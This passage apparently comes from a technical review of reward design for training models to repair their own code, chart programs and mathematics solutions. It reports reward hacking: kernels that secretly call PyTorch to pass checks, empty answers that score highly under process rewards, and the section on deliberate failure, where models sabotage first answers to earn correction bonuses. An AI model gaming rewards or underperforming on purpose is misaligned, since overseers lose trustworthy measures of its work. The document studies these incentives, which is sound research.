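Training with α = 0 reinforces the repaired drafts as much as the correct ones, while training with α = 0.75 makes them slightly less likely. But like the averaging rule MERS, PrimeEcho discourages fixable drafts only when the group contains a better one.

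### Separate training for repairs

In the multi-turn stage, only the tokens of the first kernel enter the training loss. The model isn't directly trained to write the later kernels, which only affect the reward by showing how fixable the first one is. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some improvement in repair.

Buffered Dynamic Retry trains repair separately. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the system picks one failed kernel and builds a new prompt from the task, the failed code and the error report. The prompt goes into a fixed-size buffer that drops its oldest entry when full. Later training steps occasionally draw a prompt from the buffer, and the model learns from its attempts to fix the kernel. Because the failed code is part of the prompt, it gets no reward when the repair works.

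In short runs, this raised the share of tasks solved by at least one of eight independent attempts (Pass@8) from 59.6% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.2% to 74.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, gains of seven and three tasks out of 250. Cheng and colleagues use the method sparingly and late in training because they expect too much repair practice to weaken first attempts. They also tried feedback written by a stronger model, which sped up early learning but made training less stable.

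### Results without PrimeEcho

Cheng and colleagues removed one component at a time from the training of their 27-billion-parameter model. The table gives Pass@8 and the average correctness of eight independent attempts per task, which estimates first-draft accuracy.

| Training | Average single attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 79.40% | 84.8% |
| Full reinforcement learning | 88.60% | 93.2% |
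| Without PrimeEcho | 83.50% | 88.4% |
| Without single-turn warm-up | 84.25% | 90.8% |
| Without Buffered Dynamic Retry | 83.20% | 88.6% |
| Without MirrorPop | 80.75% | 86.0% |

Without PrimeEcho, first drafts still improved on the supervised model, but by 4.1 points instead of 9.2. The share of kernels that were correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch fell from 15.0% to 13.9%. Cheng and colleagues take this to confirm that a reward centred on later turns makes a model rely on feedback.

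The 4.1-point gain may not have come from multi-turn training, though. Between supervised and multi-turn training, the model went through a warm-up stage of reinforcement learning on single attempts, and the paper gives no score for the 27B model at that point. If the warm-up had already raised the model's score above 83.50%, multi-turn training without PrimeEcho made its drafts worse. If not, the drafts kept improving, but more slowly.

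The size of the drop doesn't suggest reliance on repair either. Removing Buffered Dynamic Retry, which gives drafts no credit for repairs, hurt first attempts slightly more than removing PrimeEcho did. So did removing MirrorPop, a filter that discards training samples when the current model's probabilities have moved too far from those of the model that wrote them. Both methods and the warm-up stayed in place when PrimeEcho was removed, which may have made the drop smaller.

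Cheng and colleagues don't fully describe the reward that replaced PrimeEcho. They also report no results for other values of α, so it is unclear whether 0.75 is better than 0.5 or 1. Setting α to 1 would reward repairs only through the early-success bonus. The result supports using PrimeEcho in this system but is weak evidence about why it helped.

### Measuring the first and best turns

During multi-turn training, the average number of turns per task fell steadily while the reward rose. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign that the model was relying less on feedback. But better repairs would also reduce the number of turns. With up to three turns and the same repair rate q each time, the expected number is

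1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p stays at 0.4 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average falls from 1.90 to 1.66 without any improvement in first drafts.

Cheng and colleagues also measure first-turn accuracy and best-turn accuracy, the share of tasks solved on any turn. Together, these give the repair rate. MusaCoder usually solved the easiest KernelBench tasks on the first turn. On the two harder levels, first-turn accuracy was noticeably lower and feedback helped much more. The best test of PrimeEcho would have been to compare these curves with those of the model trained without it, but the paper doesn't show that comparison. A model that relied on repair should have lower first-turn accuracy but nearly the same best-turn accuracy.

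*MURPHY* uses first-turn scores mainly to check that multi-turn training hasn't badly damaged direct generation. That is reasonable for a method meant to improve repair, but it makes a drop of one or two points easy to dismiss.

Best-turn accuracy can also hide regressions, because it counts a task as solved even if a later turn breaks the correct program. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on both turns and the share of problems that go from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These measures matter most when no checker stops the model after a success, as in the paper's experiments.

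### Discounting and stopping

Discounting reduces a draft's credit for later turns, as PrimeEcho does, but harms repair skill less. In Kevin's training, each repair was a separate example with its own full score, so the model practised repair directly. It is less certain that discounting improves first drafts, since both Kevin and *Dr. Kernel* produced weaker first turns at the lower of the two discount factors compared.

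Some factors called discounts do something quite different. Cho and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters to revise their code without any test results, using the reward

R = γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

With their γ of 0.5, this equals r₂ − 0.5r₁. A program that is wrong and then repaired earns 1, while one that is right both times earns 0.5. They say γ keeps the first response from collapsing, but a higher first-draft score still lowers the reward.

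Even so, first-draft accuracy held up. On MBPP, their Qwen model got 45.0% right at first and 54.2% after revision, while a version that trained only the second turn got 46.4% and 48.6%. The first drafts probably held up because these models barely change their code when they revise. Before training, 93% of the base model's wrong second answers were almost identical to its first answers, so the most reliable way to get a good second draft was still to write a good first one.

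Other values of γ caused different problems. At γ = 0, the reward is only for improvement, and training often lowered the first draft's score. At γ = 1, only the second answer counts, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. Training was unstable at γ = 2, the only one of the four settings that rewards a better first draft for its own sake.

Ending a trajectory at the first success prevents a later turn from breaking a correct program, but it doesn't reduce the credit for repair. In MusaCoder, stopping early mainly saves computation, since PrimeEcho uses the best score, so a later failure wouldn't lower the reward. Cheng and colleagues don't compare training with and without this rule.

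### Teaching one skill first

A single-turn warm-up changes the model before multi-turn training starts but does not change the reward used in that training. Skipping the warm-up lowered MusaCoder's single-attempt correctness by 4.35 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model without this practice wastes its repair turns on formatting and compilation errors. But the warm-up also adds training, so part of the gain may come from the extra practice. Dai and colleagues used a similar stage before training their kernel agent, and their single-turn model was much less accurate than the final agent.

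Training on single attempts first can make a model worse at revising. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their chart model on 160,000 charts paired with correct code. Its first programs improved from 56.2 to 79.1 on a 100-point measure of similarity to the original chart, but the model then submitted the same code twice in 81.5% of cases, up from 10.9%. Further training on 7,000 examples of successful revisions cut that rate to 2.3% but lowered the first-program score to 75.2. Reinforcement learning later raised the score to 83.5.

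They also tested a reward for the first program. In the table, "first-turn weight" means adding half the first program's score to the reward, and "bonus" is the extra 0.1 for improving on the first program, which led to terrible first drafts.

| Reinforcement learning | First program | After repair | Charts improved | Same code twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
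| Bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Bonus and first-turn weight | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Repair first, then both turns | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| Repair first, then both turns with bonus and first-turn weight | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 81.1% |

The first-turn weight undid the damage from the bonus and gave the best first programs, but the model almost stopped improving its charts. The highest final score came from training repair first. In the first stage, the model wrote one program per chart and learned only from several attempts to revise it, so the first program got no reward for the repairs. In the second stage, the model learned from the final score on both turns. Adding the bonus and first-turn weight to this second stage lowered the final score by 2.5 points without raising the first program's score.

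This is the clearest measurement of how much repair skill a model can lose when its reward protects the first draft. However, the weight was never tested without the bonus, and charts differ from kernels because most chart programs already run and need only visual improvements. Tang and colleagues explain that their model was poor at revising working code, so repeating that code was safer.

Training repair first didn't fully protect the drafts either. In the main experiment, which added a reward for visual quality, a model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts scored 84.3 on its first draft. The two-stage model scored 83.5 on its first draft and 84.8 after one repair. Its first drafts also ran successfully slightly less often, 92.5% of the time compared with 95.0% for the single-attempt model.

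Sometimes a model hardly learns to repair at all. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes multi-turn training in which a program verifier checks each attempt. In its two sets of results, 94.5% and 96.7% of the successful trajectories succeeded at the first attempt. After a failure, many later attempts were empty or nearly empty. When repairs almost never work, fixability credit can't do much harm to drafts, and the repair turn is the part that needs improvement.

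### Rewards for correct and harmless changes

A correctness gate withholds extra rewards, such as those for speed or style, unless the output is correct. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma recommends a gate when a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

MusaCoder gives its speed bonus only to correct kernels. Liu and colleagues reward kernels for the share of total running time spent in code the model wrote, again only if the kernels are correct. This discourages the model from optimising a trivial step and leaving the rest to PyTorch, as in one example where the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the running time. Together with a filter that removed most such samples, the reward substantially raised the share of kernels at least 1.2 times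 as fast as PyTorch, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the reward without the correctness requirement.

The gate needs to detect cheating as well as wrong answers. Baronio and colleagues found that when a task was too hard for a model, kernels that secretly called PyTorch were often the only ones with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them strongly.

Whether a correctness gate keeps the reward tied to the first draft depends on which output must be correct. If the first draft must pass, a wrong draft gets no credit for being fixable, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every draft fails. If only the final version must pass, a wrong draft can still earn as much reward as a correct one. MusaCoder falls in between, because a broken draft can receive a quarter of the speed bonus from a fast repair.

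*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to the repair through a "do no harm" rule. A repair earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the test that exposed the bug and still passes every test the draft passed. In the median example, a repair that handles even-length lists but breaks odd-length ones would earn 0.

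A second model role then looks for remaining bugs, and another round of repair training rewards each newly passed hidden test, again giving nothing for a repair that breaks one. The first drafts come from the untrained base model, so these rewards can't make them better or worse. With up to 20 model calls per problem, the system solved an average of 34.66% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 13.41% for the base model in one attempt. Tang, Ye and colleagues tested six variations of the system but never removed the rule against breaking tests, so its contribution is unknown. The rule could also discourage a necessary rewrite, since a new algorithm that passes ten more tests earns nothing if it fails one that the old program passed by luck.

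Cho and colleagues tested a milder version, which scores each program by the share of tests it passes instead of all or nothing. A revision that breaks one test then loses some reward, but can still gain overall. On MBPP, this cut the share of tests that went from passing to failing from 3.4% to 1.9% and raised final accuracy from 51.2% to 54.2%, while first-draft accuracy stayed at 45.0%. On HumanEval, revisions also broke fewer tests (3.1% instead of 5.0%), but they fixed fewer too (4.7% instead of 9.6%). The first drafts were more accurate (29.3% instead of 24.4%), which left less to fix. Revision added about three points to HumanEval accuracy under both rewards.

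## Process rewards that measure recoverability in mathematics

In the coding experiments, a draft was usually a complete program that a test suite could check. A solution to a mathematics problem is a series of steps, but an automatic checker can usually judge only the final answer. A process reward model scores each step, so training can reward the good steps in a solution that reaches a wrong answer, and a search can abandon a bad solution early.

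A step's score can indicate whether the step is correct, or it can estimate how likely a solution continued from there is to reach the right answer. That likelihood is the step's recoverability, which corresponds to a draft's fixability. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" for both kinds of score. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates the two within one model, which first predicts whether a step contains an error and then uses that prediction to score how well the step leads towards a solution.

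### Labelling a step by what follows it

Paying people to label every step is expensive, so many researchers use Monte Carlo labels. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model write K continuations, and compare the final answers with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

- soft label = number of correct continuations ÷ K
- hard label = 1 if any continuation is correct, otherwise 0

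Suppose a model is solving 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5 and expands the left side to 3 − 2x − 8. The last term should be +8. Six of eight continuations from this step correct the error and reach the right answer, x = 3, while the other two keep it and reach x = −5. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, although a correctness label would be 0.

The hard label is the same best-of-k rule that *MURPHY* uses to credit failed programs, so it also credits more steps as K grows. But Monte Carlo labels can also be too low. If the model finishes a hard problem from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step counts as wrong.

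The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions, and their hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer. Disagreement is expected if the labels measure recoverability, since one model may fix an error that another can't, but a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues it.

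### Three sources of labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that Monte Carlo labels, which come from sampled continuations, turn a process reward model into a value model that predicts future success. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on Monte Carlo labels, labels from a larger model acting as a judge, and human labels. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from the existing PRM800K dataset and covered about 264,000.

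They then tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. In a second test, each model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, and the chosen solution was scored only on its final answer.

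| Source of labels | F1, school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems | Average F1, four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The Monte Carlo labels worked best on the school problems (GSM8K) and worst on the olympiad-level ones (Omni-MATH). On the olympiad-level problems, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels located the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed solutions and reported errors in 45.6% of the correct ones. The model trained on judge labels located the first error in 22.3% of the flawed solutions and reported errors in 4.6% of the correct ones. So leniency towards recoverable errors was only part of the problem. The high rate of false alarms fits the other kind of labelling mistake, where correct steps are marked as wrong because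 the model used for labelling can't finish the solution.

The order was reversed when the scores were used to pick from eight solutions. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of score, since a score that predicts the final answer should be good at choosing one. However, the three results are within one point of each other, and all are below the 66.2% that simple majority voting achieved.

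Zhang and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model that is good at finding errors gives these solutions low scores, which counts against it when only the final answer is graded. They tested models on 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels.

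The best way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution also depended on the labels. With Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked best, since a forecast made at the end already takes the whole solution into account. With human or judge labels, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better, because one wrong step could then give the whole solution a low score.

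To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set of 1.5 million filtered solutions reached an average F1 of 73.5. More than a year later, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that model the strongest overall in its own comparison on ProcessBench, and attributed this to large-scale supervision of individual steps.

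After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. On unfiltered data, Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, and each stricter threshold made the results worse. The most lenient rule worked best, even though it counts a wrong step as correct if just one continuation repairs it. A stricter rule probably rejects too many correct steps on hard problems.

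### Correcting the labels

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. The predicted error was the first step from which all eight continuations failed. On problems the labelling model rarely solved, this prediction often came before the true error. For the stronger Qwen model, late predictions were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair the first mistake and failed only after further mistakes. Most of the late predictions were close to the true error, and they became rarer with distance.

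Ding and colleagues used these patterns to adjust the labels. They divide a step's soft label by the model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If the model solves a hard problem 25% of the time and still succeeds 25% of the time after a given step, that step gets a label of 1. They use these adjusted labels from two steps before the predicted error onwards and hard labels for earlier steps. This lets a wrong step just before the predicted error get a label below 1.

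The division alone doesn't help with recoverable errors, because it can only raise a soft label. If the model solves the earlier equation 90% of the time, the label of the wrong expansion rises from 0.75 to 0.83. To save computation, Ding and colleagues also label every step correct when a solution reaches the right answer on a problem the model usually solves. A solution that makes the sign error and later fixes it would therefore train the process reward model to treat the error as correct.

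Even so, the method found errors well. With 197,000 training examples and no labels from people or larger judges, Ding and colleagues reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 with human labels. They report a 39-point improvement, but their baseline is the 19.9 that an untrained model scored when prompted as a judge, so the figure overstates how much cleaning the labels helped.

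*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with recoverable errors directly. A judge model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the equation example, all six successes depend on correcting the sign, so the label drops from 0.75 or 1 to 0.

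They found that labels from sampled continuations stayed far from human ones even with more samples or a stronger model. More samples give a better estimate of recoverability but don't bring recoverability any closer to correctness. Using the judge improved the labels for every model they tried for generating continuations. With one general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the labels' F1 against human labels rose from 0.521 to 0.685.

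A process reward model trained on 128,000 solutions with ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench, and one trained on labels corrected to remove the credit for self-correction scored 44.3. Xie and colleagues then ran further rounds of training in which they replaced a label with the model's own score wherever the two differed widely. These rounds, intended mainly to fix low labels on correct steps, raised the result to 57.4, a gain about as large as the first.

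In one example, a solution to the problem of finding the largest prime factor of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the judge's corrections and to 35.8 after the further rounds.

### Solutions that correct themselves midway

Many process reward models learn only from the steps up to the first error, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong. But newer reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes within a single solution.

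Yang and colleagues tested existing process reward models on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. The first set had only correct steps, while the second contained errors that were later corrected. Every model accepted a smaller share of the second set as correct. The share fell from 98% to 88% for the best model, from 93% to 59% for another, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd. That last result is surprising because Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels, which should tolerate recoverable errors. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the short solutions these models were trained on and the longer, self-correcting ones in the test.

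One proposal is to label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels everything written so far as a unit, so once an error appears, every later label is also "wrong".

Suppose the model now makes the sign error, simplifies to −2x = 10, tests x = −5 in the original equation, where it fails, and corrects the sign. Suppose also that four of eight continuations recover after the second step, and all eight succeed after the third.

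| Step | Soft label | Hard label | Yang and colleagues | *The Weakest Link Tells It All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expands with the wrong sign | 0.75 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| Simplifies to −2x = 10 | 0.50 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| Tests x = −5, corrects the sign | 1 | 1 | correct | wrong |
| Finds x = 3 | 1 | 1 | correct | wrong |

Only Yang and colleagues label the correction as good without also labelling the error as good. Labelling the whole prefix works for finding the first mistake, but as a reward it would give the model no reason to go back and fix it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also favours scores that stay low after an error, and criticises a rival model for giving high scores after a fatal one, a criticism that holds if the solution never recovers.

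Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply their rules to 1.7 million training examples. When the resulting process reward model chose among 64 solutions, it was right on 81.6% of problems from the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. On the same solutions, about a million steps in all, their labels gave 78.6% and the Monte Carlo labels 76.0%, so labels that separate errors from corrections can also be better for choosing answers.

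*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that writes the solutions. It shows the model a correct partial solution followed by a wrong step, and trains it to prefer a continuation that fixes the error over one that builds on it. The wrong step is part of the prompt, so it gets no credit for the correction. *MusaCoder* treats failed kernels the same way in its separate repair training.

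### The case for rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that process rewards shouldn't measure correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer. A reward for the final answer discourages every step of a failed solution, including a promising start. Rewarding that start lets the model explore more approaches to problems it can't yet solve.

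They score a step by its progress, which is the change in the probability of success:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

A progress reward treats recoverable errors more strictly than a Monte Carlo label does. If a model solves the equation 90% of the time from the start and 75% of the time after the wrong expansion, the error scores −0.15. A later correction that raises the chance to 100% would score +0.25 if it came immediately. The method doesn't credit a step with the progress of later steps, so the model isn't rewarded for breaking a solution in order to fix it.

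The chance of success has to come from a separate model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. Standard reinforcement learning already rewards steps according to the progress of the model being trained, so rewarding that progress again adds no new information. If the prover is very weak or very strong, most steps make no difference because it almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

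A convenient prover is the same model with K attempts, which succeeds if any of them does. Suppose a step raises the chance for one attempt from 10% to 20%:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |

Best-of-K makes Monte Carlo labels too high, but here a moderate K makes useful steps easier to distinguish from others. K = 4 also worked best when Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search.

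For reinforcement learning, they combined progress with the model's own chance of success, Q:

step reward = Q + α × progress under the prover

The experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With process rewards, accuracy was over 7% higher than with a learned score for the final answer alone, and the models reached the same level with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier attempts to add automatically labelled process rewards had gained only 1–2%. The best repairer for both models was a fixed 2-billion-parameter prover, so a repairer doesn't have to be stronger than the model it helps to train.

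This is strong evidence that future success can be a useful training signal, but the comparison was with a reward for the final answer. To show that rewarding progress also works better than rewarding correct steps, someone would have to train the same model on labels for whether each step is correct.

Relying on another model's chances can also reward steps that hurt the model's own. Setlur and colleagues set α to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. With α = 5, a step that lowers the model's own chance of success by 0.30 but raises the prover's by 0.10 has a net effect of −0.30 + 0.50 = +0.20. Their theory accounts for this risk by predicting smaller gains when the prover and the model disagree about which steps are good, and larger gains when the prover separates good steps from bad ones.

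### Do models learn to make recoverable errors?

The label studies show that Monte Carlo labels often approve wrong steps. These experiments don't show whether a model trained on such scores would write more wrong steps. Zhang, Ding, Yang and their colleagues used the scores to find errors and to choose or guide solutions, without training the model that wrote them. Xie and colleagues say they lacked the computing power for reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but they measured final answers, not the share of wrong steps. A direct test would train one model on Monte Carlo scores and another on correctness scores, then have people count the errors in their solutions.

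Rewarding recoverable steps gives the model only a weak incentive to make errors. If each step earned its hard label, the wrong expansion would earn 1, the same as the right one. With soft labels it would earn 0.75, and the right one probably more. Neither rule gives the error a higher reward, so the model would need another incentive to make it, such as saving effort. A reward for the final answer also gives the wrong step full credit when the solution recovers. When the solution fails, the final-answer reward discourages the wrong step, but the hard label still gives it 1.

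Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding recoverability can teach a model bad habits. When they used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so every such step earns a high score. Leaving the solution to the prover resembles relying on later repair, but the steps weren't wrong.

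*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) comes closer to measuring wrong steps. It trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using different mixtures of process and outcome rewards. With process rewards alone, the model often contradicted itself, and its reasoning scored 0.22 for validity, compared with 0.60 when the final answer made up a tenth of the reward. But the experiment varied the mixture of rewards, not what the step scores measured, so it doesn't show whether recoverability was the cause.

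Correctness scores can also fail badly. Gadetsky and colleagues trained models against a process reward model trained on human correctness labels. With one 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With another, it collapsed after about 30, and the model began to submit empty or nearly empty answers, which still scored highly. Their method bases a solution's reward on roughly its lowest step score, so an answer with no steps has little that could lower its reward.

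They also trained a process reward model without human labels, using its base model's judgements of where the first error was. It was less accurate at finding errors than the best supervised models but more robust as a reward. One of the 7-billion-parameter models completed its training without collapsing. The other lasted about 100 iterations before it learned to write a single sensible step and stop. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these scores averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on final answers alone.

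## Bonuses for improving on a first answer in mathematics

Process rewards score the steps within one solution, but a model can also finish a solution, review it and write a second one. In mathematics it usually has to do this without a checker, because people rarely have the answer key to a problem they need solved. In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a training method for this setting. It adds a bonus to the reward when the second answer improves on the first, and several later methods use a similar reward. Under some settings, such a bonus lets a model increase its total reward by getting the first answer wrong.

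### Why the second answer stops changing

After its first answer, the model is told that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. During training, the first and second answers are both scored against an answer key, but the model never sees the scores.

Kumar and colleagues began with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow because the model learned to repeat its first answer, which they call "behaviour collapse". On the training problems, writing the best possible first answer and leaving it alone can score as well as improving on a first answer. Only a model that has learned to correct errors gains from a second attempt at a new problem, but that strategy earns no extra reward in training.

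Supervised training also did little to improve second answers. A model trained on wrong answers paired with right ones scored 52.4% on its first answers and 54.2% on its second. Adding pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes, brought accuracy to 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Training on a fixed set of mistakes also made the model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

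### Two stages of training

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer, and it penalises the model more the further its first answers drift from those of the original model. In mathematics this penalty has 10 times the weight of the usual drift penalty, and in code it has 25 times the weight. The model therefore keeps making its ordinary mistakes and can practise correcting them.

The second stage trains both answers. The first earns r₁, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second earns

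r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns 11, keeping a right one earns 1, and breaking a right one costs 10.

The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems from MATH and on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for code.

| Task | Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | none | 52.6% | 41.4% |
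| | single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| | SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| | SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval | none | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

In mathematics, most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which the second attempt did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In code, the share it corrected nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

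SCoRe's first answers in mathematics were 1.8 points less accurate than those of the model trained on single attempts, a difference of nine problems out of 500. The bonus doesn't seem to be the cause, since removing it left first-answer accuracy at 60.0%. In code, the model solved two fewer problems on its first answer than it had before training, which could easily be chance.

The corrections also improved accuracy more than extra independent attempts did. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent, and by 10.5 points when 16 were independent and the other 16 were corrections of them.

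### When failing first pays

In SCoRe, the first answer learns only from its own reward. Suppose it also received credit for the second answer, with a discount factor γ. Its return would be

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)]

A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn γ(1 + α), and two right answers would earn 1 + γ, so getting the first answer wrong would earn more when γα > 1.

| First answer | Second answer | γ = 0, α = 10 (SCoRe) | γ = 0.8, α = 1 | γ = 0.8, α = 10 |
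|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same threshold appears in the averages. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second answers, the expected return is

(1 − γα)a₁ + γ(1 + α)a₂

For a given second-answer accuracy, better first answers raise the return if γα is below 1 and lower it if γα is above 1. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, a model with SCoRe's accuracies (60.0% on first answers and 64.4% on second answers) would have an average return of 1.47. A model that always got its first answer wrong would have the same average return if 17% of its second answers were right.

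A genuine mistake would still earn less on average than a right answer. SCoRe's model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, so a genuine mistake would earn an average of 0.8 × 11 × 0.145 = 1.28 under these settings. A right answer would earn about 1.59, even allowing for the chance that the model changes it to a wrong one. The model would earn the large reward by withholding an answer it could have given and then supplying it on the second attempt.

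Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive, because being wrong can then no longer increase the first answer's reward. A potential-based bonus would also remove it, by adding γαr₁ to the first answer's reward to cancel the later deduction.

With γ = 0, however, it is less obvious why the bonus trains the model to correct itself. By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so subtracting αr₁ can't change which second answer is best. On average, the bonus only multiplies the reward for a right second answer by 11, which gives the second answer more weight relative to the first and to the drift penalty. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress, but a plain reward of 11 for a right second answer might work as well.

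They did try passing credit back, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, and the model again collapsed into repeating its first answer. Here γα was 0.8, which is below the threshold, so two right answers still earned more than a wrong answer followed by a right one. The test shows that a small bonus may not prevent repetition, but it didn't cover values above the threshold, where the opposite failure would be expected.

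### Reports of deliberate failure

The clearest reports of models failing on purpose come from work with images. Tang and colleagues added a 0.1 bonus for improving a chart. The bonus applied to the whole run, and the first program's own score did not count toward the reward, so with any positive bonus the model could earn more by failing first. Even among charts where both programs ran, the second scored 10.11 points higher than the first on average, compared with 0.21 points without the bonus, so the model was not only submitting programs that crashed.

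Adding half of the first program's score to the reward restored the quality of the first programs, but the model could still gain by making them slightly worse on purpose. Scores run from 0 to 1, and any improvement, however small, earns the same bonus of 0.1. Lowering the first program's score by 0.02 would reduce the reward by only 0.01, and improving on it afterward could earn the full bonus. The model improved only 2.2% of its charts, so it evidently didn't learn to do this.

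*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that marks a region of an image, then adjusts it. The score is the overlap between the marked region and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The bonus for improvement is

max(0, final score − max(first score, λ × baseline))

where the baseline is the score of a strong outside model and λ is a scaling factor. Without the baseline, the overlap of the first predictions collapsed towards zero.

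Suppose the final score is 0.8 and λ × baseline is 0.5. First scores of 0 and 0.5 both earn a bonus of 0.3, so a terrible first prediction earns no extra bonus. But a first score of 0.7 would cut the bonus to 0.1. The first prediction also earns its own reward, which has to outweigh the lost bonus for the model to keep improving beyond the baseline.

In code, as described earlier, Cho and colleagues also saw first programs get worse when they rewarded only the improvement.

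In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own answers. If the model were rewarded only for accurate verdicts, it could have a similar incentive to give arbitrary first answers, which are presumably easy to recognise as wrong. *PAG* also rewards the answers themselves, which works against this incentive.

None of the reports of deliberate failure comes from mathematics, so there is little evidence, all of it indirect, that a correction bonus causes it there. The arithmetic is the same as for charts, but a model has to learn the strategy during training, and SCoRe's setting gives it no incentive to.

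### Comparing with separately written answers

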